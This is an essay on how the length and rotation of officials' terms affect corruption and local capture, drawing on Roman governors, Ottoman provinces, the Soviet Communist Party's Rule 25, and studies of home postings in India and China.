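Under the Roman Republic, a politician usually served in Rome as praetor or consul and then governed a province for a year. The senate could extend his command, and special laws gave a few men much longer ones. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, a tribune in 55 BC proposed giving the two consuls five-year commands in Syria and Spain, with the power to raise as many soldiers as they wished. The ordinary one-year term left a governor little time to build a following, but also little reason to care about the province's future.

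Suppose a governor can take 10 a year from a farm indefinitely, or 30 at once by seizing its plough oxen, after which the farm produces nothing. He gains most by leaving the oxen alone until his last year in office and then seizing them. A longer term delays this temptation but doesn't remove it, and a governor with a one-year term faces it from the start.

Gaius Verres, the best-known example of a plundering governor, ruled Sicily for three years from 73 BC. His term should have lasted one year, but the slave revolt led by Spartacus left Rome short of replacements, according to Sabidius' *Cicero extracts from fifth Verrine* (2010). When Verres returned, the orator Cicero prosecuted him for extortion.

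Part of the case concerned grain. Sicilian farmers owed Rome a tenth of their harvest, and the governor auctioned the right to collect it. The winning bidders promised Rome a fixed amount and kept any surplus. Cicero, in *In Verrem*, accused Verres of making local magistrates enforce whatever amount the collector announced, and of secretly sharing the profits. By his calculation, farmers in the district of Leontini handed over 540,000 modii of wheat in the third year (a modius was about nine litres), of which Rome received 216,000 and the collectors kept the rest, plus a surcharge of 6 percent.

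Cicero also read out official counts of the farmers in four districts:

| District | First year | Third year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontini | 84 | 32 | 62% |
| Mutyca | 187 | 86 | 54% |
| Herbita | 252 | 120 | 52% |
| Agyrium | 250 | 80 | 68% |

Verres could still boast that he had sold the tithes for a high price. Cicero compared him to a farm manager who sells the timber, the roof and the livestock, sends the owner more money than usual and pockets some himself. The owner is delighted until he finds out what has happened to the farm. Rome likewise saw each year's revenue long before it saw the damage.

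Cicero was the prosecutor and no doubt chose his districts carefully, but his counts came from public records. A letter to the consuls from the next governor, Metellus, also supported them, although Metellus was a friend of Verres and had discouraged witnesses from testifying. In it, he described his efforts to get the "surviving farmers" to sow and complained of how few there were.

The approaching end of his term gave Verres a reason to hurry, but it is less clear how far it was to blame for his plundering. Cicero told the judges that Verres knew in his third year that he was certain to leave, and so did not care if he left a single farmer behind, as the example of the oxen predicts. But Cicero also called the previous governor, Sacerdos, upright, so not everyone who expected to leave soon plundered Sicily. Verres had also probably embezzled hundreds of thousands of sesterces in his first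 official post, in 84 BC, according to Famous Trials' *Cicero Accuses Verres*, which suggests that he was dishonest before he governed Sicily.

### A gap between office and province

Many governors also arrived needing money, because candidates for office in Rome spent enormous sums. By 53 BC candidates were also fighting in the streets. One consul was wounded, and the next year began with no consuls or praetors. The senate decreed that nobody could take a command abroad until five years after holding office in the city. Cassius Dio says the senate hoped politicians would lose their craze for office if it no longer led straight to power. The delay probably also made it harder to borrow for an election, since lenders would have to wait years to be repaid from the profits of a province.

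Pompey, one of the consuls who had received a five-year command, turned the decree into law in 52 BC. The law was not applied strictly. According to a note by the historian Broughton, reproduced in SPQRome's *About Sources*, Nonius Sufenas was governing an eastern province by February 50 BC, and probably a year earlier. He had been only a tribune in 56 BC and must have held a higher office since, so he could hardly have waited five years. Civil war broke out in 49 BC, which left little time to see whether the law worked.

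### Augustus's two kinds of governor

Augustus, the first emperor, divided the provinces between himself and the senate. He kept the stronger ones on the grounds that they faced enemies or could start a serious revolt (Cassius Dio thought this was a pretext). The two groups had different kinds of governor, as Cassius Dio describes:

| | Senate's provinces | Emperor's provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Proconsul | Legate |
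| Selection | By lot among senators | By the emperor |
| Term | Normally one year | As long as the emperor wished |
| Military dress and sword | No | Yes |

The men most able to rebel therefore had no fixed term. Augustus relied on his power to choose them and to recall them at any time.

He also gave governors less need and opportunity to extract money. They received fixed salaries and instructions, and could not raise troops or collect more money than the set amount without permission. Officials called procurators handled public revenue in all the provinces, although proconsuls could still collect tribute.

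When a successor arrived, the old governor had to leave at once and be home within three months. Cassius Dio does not explain this order, but a former governor who stayed could keep calling in favours or become a rival to the new one. The order also left the two governors no time to overlap, as the US nuclear agency allows its inspectors to do, so the new governor had to learn about the province from other people.

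Dividing a governor's powers was an alternative to shortening his term. When Lucius Piso drew the governorship of Africa by lot, the emperor Caligula feared that the province's large army would tempt Piso to revolt, so he gave the troops to another official. Cassius Dio, writing almost two centuries later, says this arrangement was still in force.

### Sated flies and rebellious governors

Tiberius, who succeeded Augustus, disliked changing governors. Judea had three governors in roughly the last eight years of Augustus's reign but only two, Gratus and Pontius Pilate, in the 22 years of Tiberius's reign. According to Josephus's *The Antiquities of the Jews*, Tiberius argued that all governors take what they can, and that those who may lose their posts at any moment take it faster. He compared the provinces to a wounded man covered in flies. When a passer-by offers to drive the flies away,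 the man begs him not to, because these flies are already full and hungry ones would replace them.

Unlike the argument about oxen, this one depends on governors eventually having enough, not on their caring about the future. Suppose each new governor wants 100, perhaps to pay his debts and retire in comfort. He can take at most 60 a year, and once he has 100 he takes only 10 a year. The table shows what a province loses over twelve years, and what it would lose if governors never had enough.

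| Length of term | Governors in 12 years | Loss if governors can be satisfied | Loss if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 720 | 720 |
| 3 years | 4 | 440 | 720 |
| 6 years | 2 | 280 | 720 |
| 12 years | 1 | 200 | 720 |

Longer terms bring most of their benefit in the first few extra years, and none if a governor's greed has no limit. Verres's case counts against Tiberius's argument that governors take less once they have enriched themselves. Verres is said to have boasted that three years in Sicily would pay for the judges and the best advocates and still leave him rich, which suggests he had a target. By Tiberius's reasoning, he should have been taking less by the third year, but Cicero singled out that year as the one in which Verres stopped caring what he left behind.

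Josephus also thought that Tiberius was slow about everything, including hearing ambassadors and prisoners, so the story of the flies may have been an excuse. Long service also didn't bring stability to everyone in Judea. Gratus stayed for eleven years, but he replaced the high priest in Jerusalem four times, twice after only a year.

Cassius Dio made a different case in a speech he wrote for Maecenas, an adviser to Augustus. Maecenas argues that governors should receive salaries and serve for at least three years, unless they misbehave, and at most five. In a shorter term, they learn only the basics and leave before they can use what they have learned. Longer terms tend to make them conceited and encourage rebellion. He also says a governor should not go straight from one major post to another, because governing several provinces in a row gives him as much unbroken power as a long term in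 one. He adds that officials improve when they spend some time at home as ordinary citizens.

Dio wrote the speech more than two hundred years after its supposed date, and it probably reflects the views of an experienced official of his own time. His career broke the rule about intervals. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Cassius Dio*, he returned from governing Africa and left almost immediately for Dalmatia and then Upper Pannonia.

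Tiberius and Maecenas both thought one year was too short a term for a governor. They disagreed about the upper limit because Tiberius was worried about the burden on taxpayers, while Maecenas also considered the danger to the emperor. Judea's governors had few troops and no legion, so Tiberius could leave them in office for a decade at little risk to himself. The same policy was riskier in neighboring Syria, which had several legions.

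### The revolt of Avidius Cassius

In 175 Avidius Cassius, the governor of Syria and himself a Syrian, heard that the emperor Marcus Aurelius was dead and claimed the throne. The news was false, but by the time he learned this he had committed himself, and he prepared for war. According to Cassius Dio, the emperor's wife Faustina had secretly asked Avidius Cassius to be ready, because her husband was ill and she feared losing her position.

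Cassius quickly won over the lands south of the Taurus mountains, and the governor of Egypt joined him. But the governor of Cappadocia stayed loyal and warned Marcus. After three months and six days, a centurion and a junior officer killed Cassius. Marcus spared nearly all of Cassius's supporters and had his head buried before anyone could show it to him.

A new law then barred anyone from governing the province he came from. According to Dio, the reason was that Cassius had rebelled while governing a province that included his native district. China's rule of avoidance probably dates from the same century.

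The law removed only one of Cassius's advantages, that he came from the province he governed. He also had an army and a reputation from the war against Parthia, and he had held Syria since the 160s, far longer than the five years Maecenas would have allowed. His support in Egypt may have come partly through his father, who had once governed it. A governor from elsewhere with the same legions and as many years in the post would still have been dangerous. In 193 the governors of Upper Pannonia, Syria and Britain all claimed the throne, and none of them came from the province he governed.

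### Ottoman governors and the price of office

In the sixteenth century, a bey, the governor of a district in the Ottoman Empire, normally served for up to three years. In most provinces, only 4 to 6 percent stayed longer, according to figures from the historian Metin Kunt that appear in Colonialism Through the Veil's *Dependent Power* (2019). Later, the government reviewed governorships every year and either renewed each appointment or moved the governor elsewhere.

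Governors paid fees to the grand vizier and other officials when they took up a post, and often again to keep it. The centre earned money from each reshuffle, so it had a reason to move governors other than preventing local capture. Few governors had enough cash to pay these fees. *Tocqueville in the Ottoman Empire* (Salzmann, 2004) describes a credit system in which even powerful viziers and generals owed their careers to Istanbul's bankers.

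A governor in this position came to depend on local people, typically in these steps:

1. He borrowed to pay for his appointment and had to recover the money before the next review.
2. He brought his own household with him, but few of them knew which villages could pay or who was hiding land.
3. He was often away with the army, so he appointed a deputy, the *mütesellim*. A local man with money and armed followers could start work immediately.
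4. The deputy and the tax collectors advanced cash to the governor and recovered it from the villages, much as headmen did in the Chinese county of Ba.
5. When the governor left, the deputy offered the same services to the next one, who knew no more about the province than his predecessor had.
6. Eventually the government in Istanbul asked the deputy directly for taxes, grain and soldiers.

Power passed to those who stayed, as it did in the Qing yamen, but these people had land and armed men of their own.

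A reform of 1695 strengthened their position. The government had long sold the right to collect particular taxes for a few years at a time. It now began to sell that right for life, under a contract called a *malikâne*, for a large payment at the start and a smaller one each year. Officials defended the change with the same argument used against short terms for governors. They said that short-term collectors ruined the peasants, and that a collector who held the right for life would look after them.

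Salzmann describes a register of these contracts for Diyarbekir, in what is now south-eastern Turkey. It covers village revenues from 1697 to 1793, and clerks linked each holder to the next with pen strokes. Buyers could divide a contract into shares. Many buyers lived in Istanbul and hired people in the province to collect the revenue, so local families gained a share of it that did not depend on who was governor. The empire still moved its governors every year or two, but it no longer rotated the people who handled much of the money.

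The leading members of these families were known as *ayan*, or notables. By the later eighteenth century some of them commanded private armies and governed in their own right. In 1808 Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a notable from the lower Danube, marched on Istanbul, put a new sultan on the throne and made himself grand vizier. He died in a soldiers' revolt a few months later.

### Egypt and Constantine

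In Egypt, governors sent from Istanbul for short terms faced the mamluk beys, who headed large military households. Many members of these households had begun as slaves. The beys were not usually Egyptian by birth, but they stayed in Egypt, and their households outlasted any governor. They held the most important local posts, including command of the pilgrimage caravan to Mecca, and diverted revenue to their followers.

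Engel (2017), in *Ottoman Egypt in the mid eighteenth century*, found that governors with short tenures faced local men who had more money and political power than they did. Engel studied Ali Bey, the most ambitious of Egypt's beys, who became *şeyhülbeled*, the leading bey in the country, in 1760 and rose against the Ottoman government in 1768. The government put down the rising by 1772, and Egypt's leaders were still under Ottoman rule in the next century, though with more autonomy.

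Governors stayed longer in Constantine, in what is now eastern Algeria, where the beys answered to the dey, the ruler of Algiers. From 1567 to 1672, eight governors served an average of thirteen years each. The longest term was 25 years. From 1567 to 1837 the average was about six years, still twice the standard term.

Many of these governors married into local families, although the rules forbade it. Kelian-Hussein, a general sent to restore order in 1713, lost his first campaign against rebels in the Aurès mountains. He later succeeded after marrying into one of the leading tribes there. Ahmed Bey el Colli married the daughters of two tribal leaders, one of whom controlled the dangerous road between Algiers and Constantine. Ahmed governed from 1756 until his death in 1771, and he kept the peace and built barracks, markets and houses.

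Colonialism Through the Veil concludes that governors without such ties did not last long. That is plausible, but long tenure may also have led to some of the ties, because a governor who stays in office for fifteen years has more time to find a wife and is a better match for a powerful family.

Local ties could also be fatal. Six governors were *kuluğhlus*, men with an Ottoman father and a local mother, and only one of them avoided assassination, exile or death in battle. Local notables paid the dey to appoint one of the six, Hossein Bey, in 1806. After a failed campaign against Tunis the next year, the garrison's soldiers, the janissaries, demanded his death, and the dey had him strangled.

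The dey had another bey, Abd-Allah, beaten to death for passing on a complaint. The dey had taken trading rights from the French and given them to the English, which angered Constantine's merchants. Abd-Allah reported their protest, probably hoping to prevent an armed revolt. He looked to the dey like a governor who now served the locals, but a loyal governor would have had good reason to send the same report, and a principal who punishes such reports will stop receiving them.

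The long tenures ended in 1792. Over the next 34 years, amid plagues, famines and fighting, the province lost eighteen governors to assassination or removal, who served less than two years each on average. These short terms resulted from disorder rather than a policy to prevent capture, so a short average tenure does not by itself show that a government rotated its officials deliberately.

### Did rotation cause the notables' rise?

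Rotation alone was not enough to produce powerful notables, and notables could gain influence without it. Egypt fits the claim that rotation strengthened them, since governors came and went while local households stayed and took over. But three-year terms were already normal in the sixteenth century, two hundred years before the notables were at their strongest. Qing China moved its magistrates even faster, and its clerks gained fees and influence but did not raise armies or march on Beijing. In Constantine, local families influenced who became governor even though many governors stayed for a decade or more.

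The main rival explanation is the cost of war. Yılmaz (2016), in *Militarization of Ottoman Rumelia*, traces the trouble to the 1580s, when long wars with Iran and Austria coincided with a currency crisis. The main silver coin lost 44 percent of its silver, and prices rose. Provincial cavalrymen, who lived on fixed revenues from land grants, could no longer afford to go on campaign, and many gave up their grants. Officials whose pay had lost its value demanded more from the peasants. Meanwhile, the army needed many more foot soldiers with firearms and had to pay them in cash.

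Selling tax rights was one way to raise that cash, and the life-term contracts of 1695 also began during a war. Later wars made the government more dependent on the provinces. Engel notes that the war with Russia that began in 1768 cost about 33 million guruş, when the empire's annual budget was 14 to 15 million. Ali Bey's revolt began the same year. Notables could supply men and money that the government could not find elsewhere, and the empire's defeat strengthened their position.

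War finance explains the timing much better than rotation does, and tax farming explains how local families turned an emergency into a lasting income. Rotation helps explain why those families gained rather than the governors. A governor who expected to leave within a year or two could not build a rival network of collectors, or even find out how much the existing collectors were keeping.

Long terms might only have produced a different kind of local power, the family dynasty, which moving governors quickly made unlikely. In Constantine, Ferhat Bey became governor in 1647, and the next two governors were half-brothers who, judging by their names, were his sons. The family held the province for 25 years, until the younger brother was dismissed.

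### Decline or partnership

Salzmann compares the Ottoman Empire with France before the Revolution, where the crown also sold offices, granted privileges and relied on credit. France still ended up with a strong central state, so the sale of taxes and offices can't be enough to explain why the Ottoman Empire fell apart. Salzmann uses the comparison to question older histories, which treat the rise of the notables as part of the empire's decline, in which a once efficient government lost control of its provinces.

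Other historians describe a partnership in which the government used notables to collect taxes and raise troops at a price it could afford, and the notables needed official titles to hold off their rivals. Ali Yaycıoğlu's *Partners of the Empire* (2016) develops this view for the years around 1800. Engel's evidence partly fits this view, since the government forgave several defiant notables and gave them posts, although it declared Ali Bey a rebel.

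Whether a partnership with a local notable amounted to capture depends largely on whether the government could still replace him. A notable who sends taxes and soldiers on time serves the central government, even if he grows rich from it, so he has not necessarily captured local government. But a government that cannot remove him has to accept whatever terms he offers in a bad year. By that test, the partnership worked reasonably well in peacetime and badly during wars, when the government most needed help and had the fewest troops to spare.

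In the nineteenth century the government tried to regain control by removing some of these families. *Reconsidering Local versus Central* (Bayraktar 2020) follows two towns, Dibra in Albania and Hazro in Kurdistan, after the state exiled their hereditary rulers. The government struggled to install outsiders in such places. In 1838 an official reported that a crowd was demanding one of their own as deputy governor and would not accept anyone from elsewhere. Some officials sent to these regions asked to leave, saying the climate did not suit them, a common excuse for getting out of a posting.

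The government still needed experienced administrators, and the families it had exiled included many. It gave some of these men posts in distant parts of the empire. A man born to rule a town in the Albanian mountains could be appointed to a post in a town where he was a stranger.

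## Compulsory turnover in the Soviet Communist Party and its repeal

Many senior officials of the Soviet Communist Party could vote on the rotation rules that applied to them, unlike Qing magistrates and Ottoman governors. In 1961 the party began requiring a minimum share of its committee members to give up their seats at every election. Three years later its officials removed Nikita Khrushchev, the leader who had proposed the rule, and in 1966 they repealed it.

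The Communist Party was the only legal party in the Soviet Union, and it ran the state. It had committees at every level, from factories and districts up to regions, republics and the whole country. A regional committee's first secretary was in effect the region's governor. At the top, the Central Committee elected a small Presidium, later called the Politburo, to lead the party between the committee's meetings.

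### Rule 25

The Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1961) adopted the turnover requirement at its Twenty-second Congress, as Rule 25 of the party rules. The rule combined quotas for new members with limits on successive terms. The table converts both into years, using the normal intervals between elections set out in the same rules.

| Body | Minimum share replaced | Average stay if the quota is just met | Term limit |
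|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | One-quarter | 4 elections (16 years) | None |
| Presidium | One-quarter | 4 elections (16 years) | 3 terms (12 years) |
| Republic committees | One-third | 3 elections (6 or 12 years) | 3 terms (6 or 12 years) |
| Regional committees | One-third | 3 elections (6 years) | 3 terms (6 years) |
| City and district committees | One-half | 2 elections (4 years) | 3 terms (6 years) |
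| Workplace committees | One-half | 2 elections (2 years) | 3 terms (3 years) |

If a committee of 100 replaces 25 members at each election, its members serve four terms on average. But a quota alone allows some members to stay for life, because the same 25 seats could change hands every time. The term limits prevented this, except for ordinary members of the Central Committee, who had no limit. In the Presidium the term limit was stricter than the quota, because a body whose members can serve at most three terms must replace an average of at least a third of them at each election.

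An exemption also let officials with "generally recognised prestige" and outstanding abilities stay longer if they won three-quarters of the vote in a secret ballot, instead of the usual simple majority. Lower committees had a similar exemption. Members voted on each candidate separately, so an official could stay without having to beat a rival, as long as no more than a quarter of the voters opposed him. This was probably easy for anyone the leadership supported.

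It is unclear whether terms served before 1961 counted towards the limit. If they did not, a regional committee member who won elections in 1961, 1963 and 1965 would not have had to leave until 1967, a year after the repeal. In that case, only the quotas would have forced anyone off a regional committee before the repeal.

### What Khrushchev wanted

According to MDWiki's *22nd Congress of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, Khrushchev feared that "a gradual freezing of personnel policy" would block up the system and lead to stagnation. Under Stalin, the Great Purge of the late 1930s had killed or exiled most officials over 35, and younger men such as Leonid Brezhnev took their posts. Khrushchev had given up terror on that scale, so he needed another way to make room for new officials.

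Moscow also had trouble supervising its regional secretaries. Titov's *The role of the department for party organs in centre-periphery relations* describes the Central Committee staff who supervised them. They made 545 trips to the regions and republics in 1955, each lasting 3 to 40 days. But local leaders could win over the supervisors too. In 1958–59 officials from Kalmykia, in southern Russia, went to Moscow to complain about their new first secretary, Zhezlov. The Moscow official responsible for Kalmykia told Zhezlov about their visits and complaints. Zhezlov came from a neighbouring region, and his critics accused him of giving the best posts to his Russian friends, so an outsider could bring his own favourites. Moscow replaced him with M. A. Ponomarev, one of its own supervisors.

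The leadership did not always act, even when inspectors found serious problems. In December 1959, inspectors reported that Smolensk region had bought 212,000 pigs and 123,000 tons of grain from other regions to meet its delivery targets, and accused it of inflating its figures. The first secretary, Doronin, kept his post until a general reshuffle in 1961. Compulsory turnover allowed the leadership to replace officials like him without proving a case against them.

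### How the rule looked to local secretaries

Rule 25 set how many people had to leave but not which ones. Members formally decided this by secret ballot, but in practice Moscow controlled the important appointments. In 1956, the posts under one Central Committee department included 67 regional first secretaries and 578 heads of regional departments. A secretary could therefore expect his superiors to decide whether he had to leave.

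Rule 25 also set fixed terms without rotation. Members who reached the limit lost their seats and were not promised new posts, whereas a Qing magistrate who left a county could hope for another. The members could stand again at a later election, but by then someone else would have their job.

### The removal of Khrushchev

In 1957 Khrushchev's rivals in the Presidium tried to remove him, and he survived by appealing to the Central Committee, where he had strong support among regional officials. His opponents learned from this and spent a long time winning over regional secretaries before they moved against him in October 1964. Aleksei Adzhubei later thought that the turnover quotas and term limits had done particular damage to Khrushchev, his father-in-law.

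There were other grievances, and Titov puts most weight on Khrushchev's constant reorganisations, especially his 1962 decision to split the party into agricultural and industrial branches. Many regions then had two committees and two first secretaries, who soon began to quarrel. The reform also made the secretaries more responsible for the economy just as it was doing badly. Food prices had risen sharply that June, months after the party had promised abundance.

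The split probably mattered more than Rule 25 in Khrushchev's fall, because it took territory or powers from many secretaries at once, while the rule threatened only some of them, at a future election. Rule 25 was probably a grievance that made it easier to recruit plotters, but it is unlikely to have brought Khrushchev down by itself. The new leaders reversed the split in November 1964 but kept Rule 25 until 1966. The delay doesn't show that they minded the rule less, because only a party congress could amend the rules and the next one met in 1966.

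### What the repeal removed

The later rules of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, which include amendments from 1966 and 1971, drop the quotas, the term limits and the exemption. They keep only the principle of "systematic renewal" alongside "continuity of leadership". Without numbers, nobody could show that a committee had broken the rule. Elections also became less frequent, with up to five years between congresses instead of four. The 1986 rules, adopted under Mikhail Gorbachev, still had no quotas or term limits.

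The quota for the Central Committee had little chance to work, because the party adopted it at the congress that elected the 1961 committee and dropped it at the next one, in 1966. The committee elected in 1966 would arguably have met it anyway. The congress re-elected 144 of the 175 full members from 1961, or 82 percent, but it also enlarged the committee to 195, so the 51 newcomers made up 26 percent. A party can therefore meet a quota for new members by enlarging a committee, without removing many old ones.

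### Stability of cadres

Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev, became known for "stability of cadres", a policy of leaving party officials in their posts. In his early years, however, he oversaw the replacement of about half the regional leaders and Politburo members, as new Soviet leaders usually did to strengthen their position. Changes then became rarer, and in the Politburo they almost stopped in the late 1970s.

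Officials who did lose a job often kept their rank. Donaldson (1972), in *The 1971 Soviet Central Committee*, counted 28 jobs carrying full membership of the committee that changed hands between the congresses of 1966 and 1971. In 17 cases the previous holder moved to another job and stayed on the committee. The leadership grew old together:

| | 1961 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of Politburo members | 58 | 71 |
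| Median age of Central Committee members | 53 | 62 |
| Central Committee members over 65 | 3% | 39% |

The Politburo's average age rose by 13 years in two decades. With no changes of membership at all, it would have risen by 20.

Stability had advantages. Gorlizki (2010), in *Too Much Trust*, argues that Brezhnev turned to lasting personal relationships because they helped get things done in a cumbersome system. A factory waiting for steel, for example, might get it sooner if its regional secretary had known the secretary in the supplier's region for ten years. Officials could also plan their careers. In Krasnodar, in southern Russia, all eight of the new district first secretaries appointed in January 1967 had moved up by one rank.

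Moscow also relaxed its preference for outsiders. In *Now We'll Live! Brezhnev and Kosygin are not Khrushchev*, a study of regions on the upper Volga, Nikiforov (2025) found that Moscow often moved experienced officials from one region to another in the 1950s and 1960s, but let a local man take over in Ivanovo after 1964. Ponomarev's career shows how turnover slowed. He spent only about two years in Kalmykia, but later became first secretary of Vladimir region and stayed until 1983. The Moscow department that supervised men like him had five heads between 1953 and 1964, and then one, Ivan Kapitonov, until 1983.

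Local networks were older than this policy. In *Substate Dictatorship*, reviewed by Kokosalakis (2023), Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk trace how regional leaders built their followings. The leaders made some people dependent on them by promoting them too far and too fast, and gathered compromising material on others. The most dictatorial regional leaders emerged under Stalin. By Brezhnev's time the typical leader relied more on seniority and personal respect, which made his network more stable.

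### Long-serving leaders in the republics

Local capture was most visible in the republics outside Russia. In *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships*, Siegelbaum describes first secretaries who promoted their own people and presided over networks of bribery and illegal business. Moscow mostly tolerated this as long as the economy appeared to grow and nationalism stayed within bounds. The table compares some of their tenures with the longest Rule 25 would have allowed without an exemption.

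| Republic | Tenure of one first secretary | Years | Limit under Rule 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1950–1978 | 28 | 6 |
| Uzbekistan | 1959–1983 | 24 | 12 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1961–1985 | 24 | 6 |
| Kazakhstan | 1964–1986 | 22 | 12 |
| Georgia | 1953–1972 | 19 | 6 |
| Moldavia | 1961–1980 | 19 | 6 |

Moscow monitored these leaders through each republic's second secretary, usually a Russian or Ukrainian, who controlled appointments and was supposed to keep the republic obedient. This did not prevent large-scale fraud. In Uzbekistan, officials under Sharaf Rashidov reported huge amounts of cotton that did not exist, and Moscow paid for it.

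In Georgia, Moscow stepped in much earlier. In 1972 Eduard Shevardnadze, who had run the republic's police, replaced Vasilii Mzhavanadze as first secretary. All the party and state officials in Mzhavanadze's retinue lost their posts, and in February 1973 the newspaper *Zaria Vostoka* published details of their corruption. A new leader from the KGB, the security police, had already taken over in Azerbaijan in 1969. In Armenia, Moscow first installed Russians as second secretary and KGB chief, then in 1974 chose a first secretary who was Armenian but had studied outside Armenia.

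These new leaders were mostly locals, but they came from outside the ruling party networks. Siegelbaum finds that the networks survived them. Even a purge as large as Georgia's left in place an underground economy whose members still needed protection. Shevardnadze led Georgia for about thirteen years, more than twice as long as Rule 25 would normally have allowed.

Moscow worried about officials favoring local national interests as well as about corruption. In 1972 it dismissed Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian first secretary, for allowing too much Ukrainian influence in appointments and schools. Moscow saw this as a form of capture, though many Ukrainians may have thought he was doing his job.

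Kazakhstan's leader, Dinmukhamed Kunaev, kept his post until December 1986, when Gorbachev's leadership replaced him with Gennady Kolbin, a Russian from outside the republic. Protests then broke out in the capital, Alma-Ata, and security forces suppressed them. The next month the leadership censured Kunaev for corruption and removed him from the Politburo, as the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Politburo* (1988) recounts.

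### A sound rule or a weapon?

Events after 1966 seem to vindicate Khrushchev's warning of stagnation. The party's leadership grew old, and the same men ran republics for decades. On this view, Rule 25 was sound, and the officials it threatened got rid of it.

However, five of the six tenures in the table above began before Khrushchev fell, so he had left these men in office when he had the power to move them. Inspectors found false reporting in Smolensk in 1959, when Moscow was replacing regional secretaries often, and it was common under Brezhnev, when their jobs were safe. Production targets gave both new and long-serving officials a reason to lie. Kokosalakis criticises Gorlizki and Khlevniuk for paying too little attention to how the planned economy shaped regional politics, which is also a reason not to blame long tenure for everything that went wrong.

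The opposing view is that Khrushchev wanted Rule 25 as a weapon against rivals, and that it made officials insecure and short-sighted. The rule's wording supports part of this charge, because the leadership could influence who left and the exemption could protect its favourites, including Khrushchev himself. There is less evidence that the rule made officials short-sighted. Smolensk's short-sighted purchases of pigs to meet a yearly target came before the rule.

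The two views are compatible, since a rule with a sensible purpose can still give a leader too much power over individuals. Drawing lots for who had to leave, or abolishing the exemption, would have made it harder for a leader to use Rule 25 against particular officials, but it would not have protected the rule from repeal. A Chinese emperor could keep the rule of avoidance because magistrates could not vote him out. A Soviet leader who had given up mass terror needed the support of the officials he wanted to move, and Brezhnev gained it partly by letting them stay.

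Without a quota, renewal again depended on a leader who wanted it and was strong enough to impose it. Gorbachev was such a leader, and he replaced officials quickly. By the end of 1987, five of the nine Politburo members he had inherited in 1985 were gone. The 1986 party congress also brought the largest turnover in the Central Committee since 1961.

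## Home postings and transfers in India and China today

Every Qing magistrate was an outsider, so there are no local magistrates to compare them with. India and China today offer better evidence on whether local ties corrupt officials, because some officials serve at home and others do not, and both governments keep detailed personnel records. Most of the results support the old suspicion of local officials, but one study of Chinese provinces found that the public did better under leaders with local ties.

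### Home-state officers in India

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) has about 3,600 centrally recruited officers, who run districts early in their careers and whole government departments later. In 2015 about 466,000 people took the entrance examination for 120 places. The government assigns each recruit for life to one state or group of small states, with rare exceptions, such as for marriage to an officer serving elsewhere. India lets some officers serve in their home states, and reserves about one vacancy in three for these "insiders".

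Nearly all recruits want to serve in their home state, and in the 2006 intake 87 of 89 asked to. Recruits with better examination results have priority, so simply comparing officers posted at home with those posted elsewhere would mean comparing abler officers with weaker ones. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a detail of the allocation rule.

1. Recruits said whether they wanted to serve in their home state.
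2. The government divided each state's vacancies by caste category, and into insider and outsider posts.
3. It offered each insider post to recruits from that state and caste category. If several qualified, the one with the highest examination rank got it.
4. Recruits who missed out went to other states under a rotating roster.

A recruit's chance of going home therefore depended on how many people from the same state and caste category passed in the same year. Suppose Gujarat has one insider post a year for a certain category. If only one candidate from that group passes, he goes home even if his rank is poor, but if two pass, one has to leave. Candidates cannot control who else passes, so this part of the allocation is close to a lottery. Being the only one in a group to pass raised the chance of a home posting by 23 percentage points, when the overall average was 28 percent.

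In 2012–13, interviewers asked 831 senior civil servants, politicians, editors, business leaders and others to rate officers from one to five. The simple comparison showed no difference in effectiveness between officers at home and elsewhere. The comparison based on the near-lottery showed that serving at home lowered every score:

| Quality | Average score | Estimated effect of serving at home |
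|---|---|---|
| Resisting improper political pressure | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| Overall performance | 3.65 | −0.34 |
| Concern for the poor | 3.53 | −0.33 |
| Honesty | 3.67 | −0.30 |
| Effectiveness | 3.73 | −0.28 |

The loss of effectiveness was about half the gap between suspended officers and the rest. It was concentrated in the more corrupt states and was greatest in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka. In Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala, the effect was zero or positive.

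In the more corrupt states, the gap between home officers and outsiders was widest among those with more than thirty years of service. Outsiders who have served that long have had time to form local ties too, so ties from before the posting may do more harm than ties formed during it. But the pattern could also arise because senior officers have more power to abuse. Home officers in these states did even worse when more of their intake came from the state, perhaps because they protected one another.

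The study's main weakness is that ratings measure reputation, and people may suspect any local officer of favouritism. The result held when Xu and colleagues compared only ratings by the same person, but this does not rule out a prejudice that everyone shares. Suspensions are a more objective measure, but the evidence from them is less clear. In 2012, officers who had been the only candidate in their group were about 3 percentage points more likely to be under suspension, but that estimate rests on roughly 22 suspended officers. From 1980 to 2019, the suspension rate for home officers was no different on average, though it was higher in corrupt states.

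### Chinese auditors and their home towns

The Chinese Communist Party still moves officials between regions, as the emperors did. Party rules from 2006 limit leaders to ten years in the same important post and call for rotation in sensitive fields such as personnel and law enforcement, according to *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* (2017). But transfers between provinces mainly affect the top provincial leaders, and most officials below them are natives who have never worked elsewhere.

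In China, a province's chief auditor usually comes from a post within the province and oversees the audits of all its cities, sometimes including the one where he was born. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether auditors go easy on their home towns. It covered 277 cities from 2006 to 2016 and compared each city's audits in years when the chief auditor was born there with its audits in other years. Audits under a native found 38 percent less suspicious spending, though the number of audits stayed about the same.

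One possible innocent explanation is that city officials behave better under a native auditor because he may know where money tends to disappear. If so, the effect should be weaker in his first year, when he audits spending that officials planned before they knew he was coming. Chu and colleagues found no clear sign that it was.

The shortfall under native auditors was about 25 percent in years when a mayor or city party secretary left office and 49 percent in other years. When one of these officials leaves, the law requires an audit supervised by the province's Organization Department, which manages Party careers. This supervision makes leniency riskier for a native auditor but does not reduce his knowledge, so the difference points to favouritism.

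Companies owned by local governments also did more to raise their reported profits under a native chief auditor, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward or by cutting research. The increase in this behaviour was about a quarter of the normal variation within a firm. This evidence is useful because it comes from the firms' accounts rather than the auditor's findings, although such behaviour is often legal and can have other causes.

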